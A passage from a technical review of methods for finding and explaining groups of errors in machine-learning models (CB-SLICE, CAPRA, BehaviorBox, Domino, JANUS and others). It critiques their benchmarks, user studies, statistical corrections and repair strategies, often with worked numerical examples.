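where *D*₀ measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when the concept is set to absent, and *D*₁ when it is set to present. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

This formula gives little weight to corrections to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to a concept that is in fact absent. *D*₁ is then zero, because the second part of the model already treats the concept as present, and *D*₀ gets a weight of only 1%, even if correcting the concept would reverse the prediction. The selection still produced better slices than the full list did on Waterbirds.

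CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's confidence in the selected concepts. Two extra terms in the objective reward slices whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. The members of a slice should therefore share a mistake, such as a "3" read as a "2". CB-SLICE describes each slice by the concepts that would most change an image's membership if their values changed, and reports whether the model predicted those concepts correctly.

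### CB-SLICE against the other methods

Konforti and colleagues scored the methods by precision-at-10 and by *matched ground-truth group frequency* (MGF), the share of the whole best-matching discovered slice that belongs to the ground-truth slice. The next table shows precision-at-10 in per cent, with MGF in brackets, for concept models whose two parts the researchers trained one after the other:

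| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 72 (17) | 63 (45) | 70 (51) | 44 (20) |
| GEORGE | 22 (13) | 49 (17) | 83 (69) | 17 (9) |
| HiBug2 | 20 (25) | 55 (51) | 60 (49) | 50 (56) |
| Spotlight | 5 (4) | 0 (9) | 20 (10) | 5 (1) |
| CB-SLICE | 78 (70) | 92 (66) | 82 (76) | 95 (90) |

CB-SLICE scored highest in every comparison except precision-at-10 on MetaShift, where GEORGE did about as well. Its lead in MGF is much larger, but a good part of that comes from discarding the images that the model classified correctly. On Waterbirds, the accuracies reported for this model imply that it misclassified about 31 landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Sorting these errors by true class would give an MGF of (91 + 27) ÷ 2 = 59%, far above Domino's 17%. The same calculation gives about 61% on MetaShift and 66% on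 MNIST-Sum. CB-SLICE still beats these baselines by 11 to 24 points.

The other methods also ran under unfavourable settings. HiBug2 had to search all classes together, because slices within a single class were too small for precision-at-10. Only 17% of a "birds on water" slice is then landbirds, which form the ground-truth slice, and the rest is waterbirds. Domino used between 2 and 14 slices instead of its default 25. Spotlight's scores come from the version in the Domino package, whose default settings may stop the search too early.

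One of the CelebA targets is also unclear. Konforti and colleagues name women with heavy makeup as an error slice, but they report accuracies for lipstick instead. The model was right on 98% of women wearing lipstick and only 68% of those without it.

Like precision-at-10, MGF does not measure recall. Konforti and colleagues accept that it may favour many small slices, but argue that these can isolate distinct failures within a broad group.

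### What a concept can explain

The concepts can distinguish errors in predicting concepts from errors in using them. In one Waterbirds slice, the model misjudged some landbirds as medium-sized and so misclassified them, because about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The background alone would not explain these errors well, because the model correctly classifies about 80% of landbirds on water. In an MNIST-Sum slice, the model recognised both digits as "1" but gave the wrong sum. Most such pairs in the training data were red, but those in the slice were not, so the second part of the model had seen few examples like them. A developer might address the landbird errors with better size labels and the digit errors with more examples of the pair.

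CB-SLICE explains each group of errors with a set of named concepts that the model uses in its calculation. Because the method analyzes only errors, the user has to check how often the model fails on other images with the same concepts. If the list of available concepts lacks the one that matters, the explanation can only use the nearest ones.

The explanation applies to the concept model, which may have different weaknesses from the classifier a developer wants to examine. On Waterbirds, an ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land, and the concept model in the table 47.7%. For blond men in CelebA, the figures were 95.6% and 76.9%. Konforti and colleagues point out that a concept model can be built on top of an existing network, but a developer would still need to check that the two models make the same errors.

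### CAPRA: attributes estimated from medical images

Hospitals often lack the records needed to split a model's results by age, sex or image quality. CAPRA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Metadata*, estimates these attributes from the image itself. It trains or obtains a separate predictor for each attribute, which gives a probability for each possible value, such as an age between 55 and 64. It then corrects these probabilities using a small set of patients whose records are available. CAPRA gives most weight to attributes that it can predict reliably and across which the model's performance differs most.

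When a model graded eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, its performance differed most by age, with a gap of 18.2 percentage points. For skin lesions, performance differed most by the lesion's location on the body, with a gap of 50.3 points. The estimated groups agreed with the recorded ones for 83.3% of the eye photographs and 81.7% of the skin lesions. On CheXpert chest X-rays, agreement on the direction of the X-ray beam was 70.5%, slightly below the 72.2% for clusters based on the images alone. For the eye photographs, 2% to 5% of the metadata was enough to get most of the benefit from correcting the probabilities.

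Li and colleagues also used the groups in five training methods designed to improve performance on weak groups. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was deep feature reweighting on CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

CAPRA describes a group of errors by an attribute that a doctor would recognise, but its "over 65" group consists of images that resemble those of patients over 65. A doctor has to judge whether the errors are related to age itself or to something that often accompanies it, such as a cloudy lens. Li and colleagues warn against treating the estimated attributes as recovered records, and they tested CAPRA on only one outside dataset.

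### BehaviorBox: described differences between language models

When a language model continues a text, there is no single correct answer, so an error slice is harder to define. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) avoid this problem in *BEHAVIORBOX* by comparing two models and searching for contexts where one predicts the actual next word better than the other.

BehaviorBox represents each word by 768 numbers that describe it in context and two for the probabilities that the models gave it. It scales these two numbers up to 70% of the total magnitude so that the context doesn't outweigh them. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each list of numbers from a few of 3,000 learned features. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly and keeps the feature if the models' probabilities for those words differ enough. The language model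 Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and checks a description of each remaining feature, and the researchers correct or discard bad descriptions.

They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models from 2023 and 2024, on about 80 million words. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted the text much worse on average than the base version, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements. The Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal averages but the most differences, many in the use of tabs and quotation marks.

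Tjuatja and Neubig then checked whether such differences also appear in text the models write. They chose eight strings from the descriptions and counted them in 500 texts from each of the larger models. Six differed significantly in the expected direction. With a strict correction for eight tests, only three would remain significant: tabs, commas and "https".

BehaviorBox describes where two models differ, but not what in their training or design caused the difference. The better model may still predict the words badly. The features also vary with the autoencoder's random starting point, so a user may need several runs and has to decide which differences matter. Several descriptions in the published lists are near-duplicates, such as four about references to original illustrations in HTML files.

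## A user study of whether slices lead people to correct conclusions

Benchmarks such as dcbench and SpotCheck score slices against known error slices, which does not show whether people who look at the slices would draw correct conclusions about the model. Eyuboglu and colleagues left user studies of Domino to future work. Plumb and colleagues proposed a study in which people would describe slices and researchers would then test the descriptions. The same four researchers ran it, and Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

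### Sixty slices and 180 descriptions

The team trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs and did not plant any errors. They used five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They searched the photographs of each kind separately, so every error was an object that the network had missed. For each kind, they took the top four slices from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four groups of randomly chosen errors, which made 60 slices in all.

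The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or had worked in the field. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source a slice came from. Three people saw each slice. For each slice, participants looked at the top 20 photographs, with the network's errors outlined in red, and described one group on which they thought the network did badly. They then marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write.

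In a pilot, people often described a slice as two groups joined by "or", such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal. The final instructions ruled this out because the methods are meant to return one group per slice. Since SpotCheck had shown that methods often merge error slices, some of the "or" descriptions may have been accurate.

To test a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the test photographs of that object by their similarity to the text. They looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that matched the description under written rules. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, a photograph had to show a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. The researchers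 found at least 15 matching photographs, the minimum required, for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

### Domino helped, but coherence did not predict correctness

| Source of slices | Descriptions tested | Correct | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 44 | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 51 | 35% | 8.8 |

(The group sizes in the paper's appendix add up to 138. Those in the table fit both the published percentages and the total of 136.)

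Only Domino's lead over the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). The p-value was 0.38 for PlaneSpot against the baseline and 0.06 for Domino against PlaneSpot. Domino's lead over the baseline remained significant when the researchers set the required gap anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Even if all 16 of Domino's untested descriptions were wrong and all nine of the baseline's were right, Domino would still lead by 53% to 45%.

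However, the significance tests treat the descriptions as independent, even though each participant wrote 12 of them and each method supplied only 20 slices. The p-values therefore understate the uncertainty.

The baseline's 35% also shows that people can write a correct description without a coherent slice. Someone who knows a little about image classifiers might guess that they miss small or partly hidden objects. A correct description therefore identifies a group on which the network performs poorly, but the person may not have inferred it from the slice.

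Participants found Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than random errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these slices. With 85 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.14 and 0.29, which rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

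People also described the same slices differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that all three described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, all three descriptions differed. The standard for equivalence was strict enough that "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" would count as different groups. However, the researchers were lenient in accepting two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did, and the annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs accepted this way.

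Even a correct description can be hard to apply. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people descriptions of a language model's typical failures and asked them to predict its errors. Their predictions improved on questions from 10 subject areas and got worse on questions from 4 others, where people seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them.

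### How a coherent slice can misrepresent a group

Plumb and colleagues' zebra example helps explain why a coherent slice can lead people to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of zebras with people, the model is right on 180 of them, and a method returns the 20 errors as a slice. The slice is coherent, and the model's accuracy on it is 0%. A participant would naturally describe it as "zebras with people". But the model's accuracy on all 200 photographs is 90%, and if it is also 90% on zebras in general, zebras with people are not an error slice.

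The methods may return such a slice because they search for errors. PlaneSpot, for example, ranks slices by error rate times number of errors, so the 20 errors alone would score 1.0 × 20 = 20, while all 200 photographs would score 0.1 × 20 = 2. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains their result.

Looking at the same 20 photographs again cannot reveal the problem, because the model's accuracy on them would still be 0% even if ten more people agreed on the description. Testing only on the other 180 doesn't work either, because the model would score 100%.

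Choosing photographs by the description alone, without regard to the model's answers, does work. If the model is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, it should get about 36 of 40 newly collected ones right. The chance that it gets 28 or fewer right, at least 20 points below 90%, is about 1 in 2,600.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* reports that one of the captions generated for Domino's slices was "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The description was coherent, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it.

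### How fresh were the study's photographs?

Johnson and colleagues took their matching photographs from the same test set that the methods had searched, and they do not mention excluding those participants had already seen. This could make a wrong description look correct. If a sample of 40 zebra photographs included all 20 errors, the model's accuracy on it would be 50% instead of the true 90%.

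The problem may also have favoured Domino. Domino's slices are groups of neighbouring CLIP embeddings, and the researchers also used CLIP to find photographs that matched the descriptions, so a search for a description of a Domino slice may be more likely to return photographs from that slice. Repeating the test on photographs from outside the test set would show how much of Domino's lead depends on this.

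CLIP also tends to return photographs that are unusually easy or hard. The network recognised broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs, but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli". For skis, accuracy was lower in CLIP's sample (62%) than overall (74%). The researchers used these CLIP samples as the comparison groups in their main analysis, so that both sides of each comparison would have a similar bias. A described group of broccoli photographs with 65% accuracy would therefore be 23 points below its comparison group, even though it would be 7 points above the class as a whole.

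They therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways. One compared the matching photographs with the whole class. The other also changed the search, so that it looked for photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the plain name of the object. These are the shares of correct descriptions, in per cent:

| Source of slices | Main analysis | Compared with the whole class | Whole class and changed search |
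|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 |

The methods rank in the same order all three times, and Domino's lead over the baseline is always significant. The number of fitting photographs never predicts correctness. But the overall share of correct descriptions ranges from 37% to 68%, so Domino's 73% is not a reliable estimate of how often its users will be right.

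All of these figures come from one small network and photographs of everyday objects. The participants knew about machine learning but did not need special knowledge of the objects, such as giraffes and broccoli. Johnson and colleagues point out that clinicians or content moderators might interpret slices from their own fields differently. A radiologist would probably notice a chest drain that a computer science student would overlook.

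### Testing a description while writing it

Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 photographs they were shown, and one wanted to retrieve others to test the description. AdaVision, the tool presented in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, searches a collection of five billion pictures for ones that match a description the user types. The user marks the ones the model gets wrong. The tool then searches for pictures similar to those failures, and a language model suggests more descriptions to try.

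Forty people with training in machine learning or a related field used AdaVision and a basic text search for 15 to 20 minutes each. With AdaVision, 12 people found two or more groups on which the model often failed, compared with one person using the basic search. Because AdaVision steers users towards failures, the pictures they collect exaggerate the failure rate, just as a slice does. When the researchers compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's, they therefore left out pictures that users had already seen.

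Another approach is to find every matching example in an existing dataset. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, present SemSlicer, which has a language model label whether each text matches a description such as "related to Muslims". They estimate that this costs between $0.26 and $9.56 for 6,000 online comments, compared with $432 for human annotators. With some human help in writing the instructions, the labels had an average F1 score of 76% across 26 known groups, though only 11% for comments about men. SemSlicer's slices still revealed all seven groups on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm.

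Zhang's team uses a vision-language model to score how strongly each object in a photograph fits a description. Their method, GH-ESD, keeps the description if errors become more frequent as the score rises. This test includes correct predictions as well as errors, so 20 misclassified zebras could not pass it on their own. But GH-ESD calculates the trend in many overlapping windows, which may contain as few as five objects, and uses the steepest trend, so a short run of errors could produce a steep trend by chance.

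### Decoys for a search over many groups

Chance becomes a serious problem when a search covers many groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of photograph, and someone checks 200 unrelated groups of 20 photographs each. Each group has a 1.1% chance of showing 70% accuracy or less. On average, about two of the 200 will do so, and the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Including every matching photograph in the dataset would not help, because these groups did have more errors in this sample. Only new data would show that the gap was due to luck.

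In June 2026, Repantis and colleagues released JANUS, a procedure for deciding which of many candidate patterns to report. The user supplies a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is long", because JANUS does not search for slices itself. The user also divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, JANUS takes the error rate among discovery examples that have it and subtracts the rate among those that do not.

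It then makes *decoys*. A decoy is a copy of one of the properties with its yes and no labels shuffled at random among the examples. The number of each stays the same, but any link with the model's errors is now accidental. The gaps in error rate for the decoys therefore show how large a gap can arise by chance. If *R* of the *L* real properties and *D* of the *K* decoys have gaps at least as large as some threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is

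(*L* ÷ *K*) × *D* ÷ *R*.

Suppose that six of 10 properties and eight of 200 decoys pass. Since 4% of the decoys passed, about 0.4 of the 10 properties would be expected to pass by luck, which is 6.7% of the six that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated percentage is no more than 10%. Each property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the holdout set.

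Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on 160 questions that required the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others. Six of the ten properties passed both stages. Five were versions of the same long-chain problem, and the sixth described a group of questions with fewer errors than the rest.

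No property passed on either of the two public benchmarks, MuSiQue (150 questions that require several facts) and LongBench v2 (115 questions about documents). But one of SliceLine's LongBench groups had an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall.

In a separate analysis of the LongBench questions, 20 of 34 candidate properties had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one, a high density of names and similar phrases, had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts with that property. In the holdout set, the gap shrank to 5 points, so no property was left to report. The true gap may not be zero, but the first estimate was probably much too large.

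The decoys offer no clear advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. At the same 10% setting, that procedure selected the same six properties in the lookup test and none on the benchmarks. It also gave fewer false alarms when the researchers shuffled the LongBench errors to remove any real pattern. It confirmed at least one property in 1.4% of runs, compared with 8.5% for JANUS. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's rate to 3.7%.

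A stricter procedure also misses more real error slices. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a gap in about 80% of runs when the gap was 36 or 37 points with the first two sample sizes, and 46 or 47 points with LongBench's.

In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with an automated system that forms and tests hypotheses about a model's failures. In one case, involving questions about charts, the system screened nine possible warning signs, and only one remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The system records each hypothesis and its test before running the test, which prevents later adjustments. But in pilot runs, the held-out data contained too few examples of each failure to support many hypotheses, so the researchers tested the hypotheses on the same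 data used to form them and kept separate data only for checking the final repairs. Fixing a test in advance does not remove the selection effect if the hypothesis comes from the same errors it is tested on.

Repantis and colleagues give a formula for how much holdout data a developer would need. If the true error rates are 60% inside a group and 40% outside it, and the group makes up half of the data, an 80% chance of passing the holdout check alone requires about 68 holdout examples in total. That number rises to about 360 if the group makes up 5% of the data, and to about 1,700 if it makes up 1%.

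## Why finding an error slice does not explain its cause

Testing an error slice on new data can confirm that the model does badly on it, but doesn't establish why. The remedy depends on the cause. More training images help if the model has seen too few similar ones, but they don't correct wrong labels in the test set.

GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD all use embeddings and some combination of labels, predictions and losses. Two error slices with different causes can have the same values for all of these. A rule that infers the cause from those values alone must assign both slices the same cause, so it will be wrong about at least one.

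Suppose a slice consists of 100 photographs taken on land and labelled "waterbird", and the network classifies 40 of them as landbirds. Those 40 may really be landbirds that annotators mislabelled, in which case the network classified all 100 photographs correctly, although its measured accuracy is 60%. Or all 100 may be waterbirds, and the land in the background caused the 40 errors. The labels and predictions are the same in both cases, and the losses can be too. The embeddings can also match, because an embedding leaves out much of a picture, possibly including the bill and feet that distinguish the birds.

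A developer might respond by collecting 1,000 more photographs of this kind. If wrong labels caused the errors, annotators with the same error rate would add 400 more wrong labels to the training set. If the network's reliance on the background caused them, the new photographs could teach it to rely less on the background.

The argument applies to what an algorithm can conclude from these values. A person who knows birds could identify the cause by looking at the photographs. The values can also provide some evidence, since wrong labels often produce very high losses, as they did in Spotlight's Amazon reviews. But a network that confidently relies on the background produces high losses too, so a guess based on loss requires an assumption about how common each cause is. InfEmbed and CB-SLICE also use information from the training examples and the effect of changing a concept, but they still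 leave part of the explanation to the user. The dcbench benchmark doesn't test whether a method identifies causes, since a method can score perfectly without distinguishing the benchmark's rare, correlation and noisy-label slices.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, give a mathematical example. A model predicts *y* as φ*x*, and the loss is the squared error. In one process, *x* is *y* plus random noise, and the average of *y* changes from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, *y* is *x* plus noise, and the average of *x* changes from μ₁ to μ₂. Either way, the average loss changes by

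(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²).

With φ = 0.5 and an average that rises from 0 to 2, the loss increases by 1 in both cases, from 0.5 to 1.5 in the first and from 1.25 to 2.25 in the second. Someone with all the data could therefore tell the cases apart, so the example proves only that the size of a performance gap is not enough to identify its cause. Zhang and colleagues base the general claim on an established result that observations alone do not usually reveal which variable causes which.

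### Four candidate causes

The training data may contain too few examples of the slice, or the model may rely on a spurious correlation that does not hold there. The labels may be wrong, or the inputs may be too ambiguous for any model to classify reliably.

In the GEORGE paper, Sohoni and colleagues divide the causes more coarsely, into *inherent hardness* and *dataset imbalance*. They define inherent hardness as the lowest error that any model can achieve on the worst subclass. Training to minimize error on the worst subclass can correct the effects of imbalance, but it can't reduce inherent hardness.

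In their linear example, ordinary training fails on rare subclasses purely because of imbalance. If a rare subclass makes up a share α of its class, ordinary training achieves a worst-subclass accuracy of at most a constant times α, which tends to zero as α shrinks. Group DRO with the true subclass labels achieves at least 1 minus a constant times α. The failure therefore comes entirely from how ordinary training treats the rare subclass, which is not inherently hard.

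This division leaves out wrong labels, because in Sohoni and colleagues' model the class label always follows correctly from an example's attributes. It also treats rarity and spurious correlation as one cause. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land are rare and are also exceptions to the usual link between bird and background. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the 56 images of waterbirds on land and paste 95% of the landbirds onto water as well. Waterbirds on land would be as rare as before, but the background would no longer predict the label. If a network trained on these images still failed on waterbirds on land, the link between background and label could not be the reason.

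Inherent hardness also depends on which inputs the model receives. A lung condition that is invisible on one X-ray may be visible on a second one taken from the side, so a model given both images may avoid an error that no model could avoid with only the first.

Each candidate cause suggests a test:

| Cause | Intervention that should reduce the error | Result that would count against the cause |
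|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Enlarge the whole training set in the same proportions, which leaves any correlation unchanged | The error in the slice stays the same |
| Spurious correlation | Change only the suspected feature in the slice's images, such as the background | The predictions stay the same |
| Wrong labels | Ask experts to relabel a sample without seeing the model's answers | The experts confirm the labels |
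| Inherent ambiguity | Add information, such as a second view | Experts agree on the answer from the original image alone |

Relabelling is often the easiest first step. In the slice with 40 errors, suppose an expert checks ten of the errors at random and confirms all ten labels. If half of the 40 labels were wrong, this would happen about once in 4,600 such checks. If only four were wrong, it would happen 30% of the time. A small check can therefore rule out wrong labels as the main cause but not as a minor one. The errors in a slice may well have several causes. For example, 15 could come from wrong labels and 25 from the background.

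Editing an image is a fair test only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses methods that generate such edits automatically and use a second program to reject invalid ones. In a simplified linear model with noiseless training data, accepting a single invalid edit can make the classifier ignore the feature it should use.

### The feature at fault may be missing from the slice

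People who examine an error slice look for what its members have in common. In the chest-drain case, the missed pneumothoraces all lack a drain. A radiologist who saw only those images would have to notice that the drain was missing, and would probably need to compare the images with the cases the network got right.

Domino's naming step does make such a comparison, because it subtracts the class average from the slice average. But if the embedding represents drains, the phrase "chest drain" would get a strongly negative score and appear near the bottom of the list, while a reader looks at the top.

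*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in ImageNet. Many of the training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre naming a carton factory or contact person, but none of the validation images of cartons do. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images. A search of the validation set could return cartons as an error slice, but nobody could find the watermark by looking at the images in that slice.

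Li and colleagues then added a similar watermark to every validation image. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because the network misclassified other objects as cartons. This is good evidence that the network uses the watermark, but it doesn't show how well the network would recognise ordinary cartons if it had never seen the watermark. Testing that would require retraining the network without the watermarked images.

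### A shared feature may only accompany the cause

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays. The paper looks for cohesive groups so that one can attribute the model's performance within a group to a shared characteristic. But cohesion only shows that the members share the characteristic, which may not affect the model's performance.

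MCSD's slice of healthy patients in CheXpert consisted of X-rays taken from the left side. One might conclude that the network struggles with side views. Suppose, though, that it is right on 95% of healthy lungs without old scars and 55% of those with them, whatever the view. If 80% of the side views but only 10% of the frontal views show scars, its accuracy is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63% on side views, and
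0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% on frontal views.

The view makes no difference to the model here, yet side views would be a coherent error slice with a gap of 28 points.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), a third variable explains such a performance gap if, among patients with the same value of that variable, the model's scores and the true outcomes have the same joint distribution in both groups. If lung scarring is that variable, giving both groups the same mix of scarred and unscarred lungs would remove the gap. This explanation is statistical, and the scars may themselves accompany something else, such as age or a particular scanner.

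A more direct test would compare frontal and side views taken of the same patients on the same day. If the network raises false alarms equally often on both, the view is not the cause. A developer can run these tests only on variables that someone has recorded or thought to vary.

### Retraining on examples like those in the slice

Yu and colleagues tested whether MCSD's slices help to improve a model. On CelebA, the method had picked out blond men, so the researchers moved all the blond men in the validation set into the training set. For the other faces, they added the images in the slice itself, since no label covers women in vintage-style pictures. On CheXpert, they added frontal X-rays of ill patients and left-side X-rays of healthy ones. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly chosen validation images. They retrained each network three times, with these results for worst-group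 accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Original | With random images | With targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 37.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 |
| CheXpert | 40.3 | 50.0 | 70.1 |

Average accuracy hardly changed on CelebA and rose from 86.7% to 88.7% on CheXpert with targeted images.

The random images are an important control because they account for 4.6 points of the gain on CelebA and 9.7 on CheXpert. The CelebA figure is surprisingly large. If men make up about 6% of the blond faces in the validation set, as they do in the training set, the researchers added roughly 180 blond men and 170 other faces. Together these equal about 0.2% of the training set's size, and so few random images should barely affect the network. The paper gives no spread for the original result, so part of the 4.6 points may be due to chance. The 17.4-point difference between targeted and random images is a better measure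 of what the slice contributed.

The result shows that the slice was useful, but not whether the network failed on blond men because they were rare or because of a spurious correlation. Adding images of blond men gives the network more examples of a rare group and weakens the link in the training data between being male and not being blond. Consistent labelling errors could also produce such a gain. If annotators had labelled one shade of light brown as blond, more images with that label would teach the network to make the same mistake, and its measured accuracy would rise.

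On CheXpert, the added images probably also changed the balance between the classes. Most chest X-rays are frontal, so the researchers probably added most of the ill patients in the validation set but only a minority of the healthy ones. The original network did much worse on ill patients than on healthy ones. Training on more ill patients tends to make a network report illness more often, which would raise accuracy on them whatever the view. Adding the same number of ill patients and the same number of healthy patients as in the targeted set, but with randomly chosen views, would show how much the view contributed.

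### A method that presumes imbalance

Some newer methods move directly from finding slices to repairing them, which requires assuming a cause. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) groups texts by their embeddings and the model's predictions, then compares each label's share of the group with its share of the whole dataset. If a label makes up 20% of the dataset but only 5% of the group, its deficit is 15 percentage points. A language model then rewrites the texts with that label on which the model has the highest loss, without changing the label. The new texts are added to the training set, and the process repeats over eight rounds.

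AIA² had the best worst-group score on all five of the paper's datasets, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Imbalance also appears to have been a problem in some of this data. Rao and colleagues compared 39 combinations of company and label in a set of business reviews, and those whose deficit shrank most tended to gain the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When they chose the texts to rewrite at random within each group, the worst-group score fell by 7.2 points on defence and security documents, but by only 0.1 on hateful posts.

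The method can do harm if the labels are wrong. Texts with wrong labels tend to have high losses, so they are likely candidates for rewriting, and each can produce two or three new texts with the same wrong label. The filter for new texts would not reliably catch this, because it compares the model's prediction on the rewritten text with its prediction on the original. If the model disagrees with the label on both, the rewritten text passes easily. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that generated texts may contain label noise. A deficit may also simply reflect the world, since negative reviews will be less common for a company that serves its customers well.

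### Repairs that harm other slices

Li and colleagues show that repairing one weakness can worsen another. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for training models to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object at the side. In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images, and so does the object, such as a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car. Both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of images.

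One of the repairs they tested, SUBG, discards training images until all the labelled groups are the same size. The paper reports how far accuracy falls when the background or object is unusual. Subtracting those gaps from the accuracy on images with the training set's usual mix gives the following, in per cent:

| Training | Usual mix | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
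|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

With object labels alone, SUBG nearly eliminated errors on unusual objects, but accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell by 49 points. The network had apparently stopped relying on the object and relied more on the background. With both sets of labels, SUBG narrowed both gaps, but mainly by doing worse on the usual images, probably because it had discarded so many of them. Group DRO with both sets of labels achieved a much better balance.

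Methods that infer the groups from a model's errors have the same problem. "Just train twice" gives extra weight to the errors of a briefly trained first network. After one pass through the data, that network relied mostly on the background, and reweighting its errors narrowed the gap for unusual backgrounds from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the gap for unusual objects from 11.2 to 13.3. When the first network was trained for two passes instead, it relied about equally on backgrounds and objects. Reweighting its errors then narrowed the object gap to 5.3 points but widened the background gap to 23.3.

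A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy may miss such harm. In Alavi's linear model, covering more spurious features with valid edits never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on individual groups. The SUBG network with object labels fits this pattern. Its accuracy rose by 2.3 points on images where both features are unusual but fell sharply on unusual backgrounds. After any repair, a developer should measure every known slice again and search for new ones.

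The groups with the clearest performance gaps may be the wrong ones to train on. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), models relied on a spurious attribute, and their AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test sets where that attribute was not correlated with the label. The models also performed very differently across groups defined by another attribute, and a developer would normally have chosen those groups to train on. How well group DRO and resampling worked depended heavily on the choice of groups.

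### Attributing a performance gap to its causes

Researchers also try to attribute performance gaps to causes directly. They mostly compare two settings, such as a model's training data and data from a new hospital, to find which differences between them account for the drop in performance. These attributions require assumptions that slice discovery does not make.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into three parts. Suppose that a model's training population is half group A and half group B, with error rates of 20% and 40%. In a new region, half the people are from group B, where the error rate is now 50%, and half are from a new group C, where it is 60%. The overall error rate rises from 30% to 55%. Only group B occurs in both places, so it serves as the point of comparison:

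- 40% − 30% = 10 points, because the shared group was already harder than average;
- 50% − 40% = 10 points, because the same kind of person now has different outcomes;
- 55% − 50% = 5 points, because the new group is harder still.

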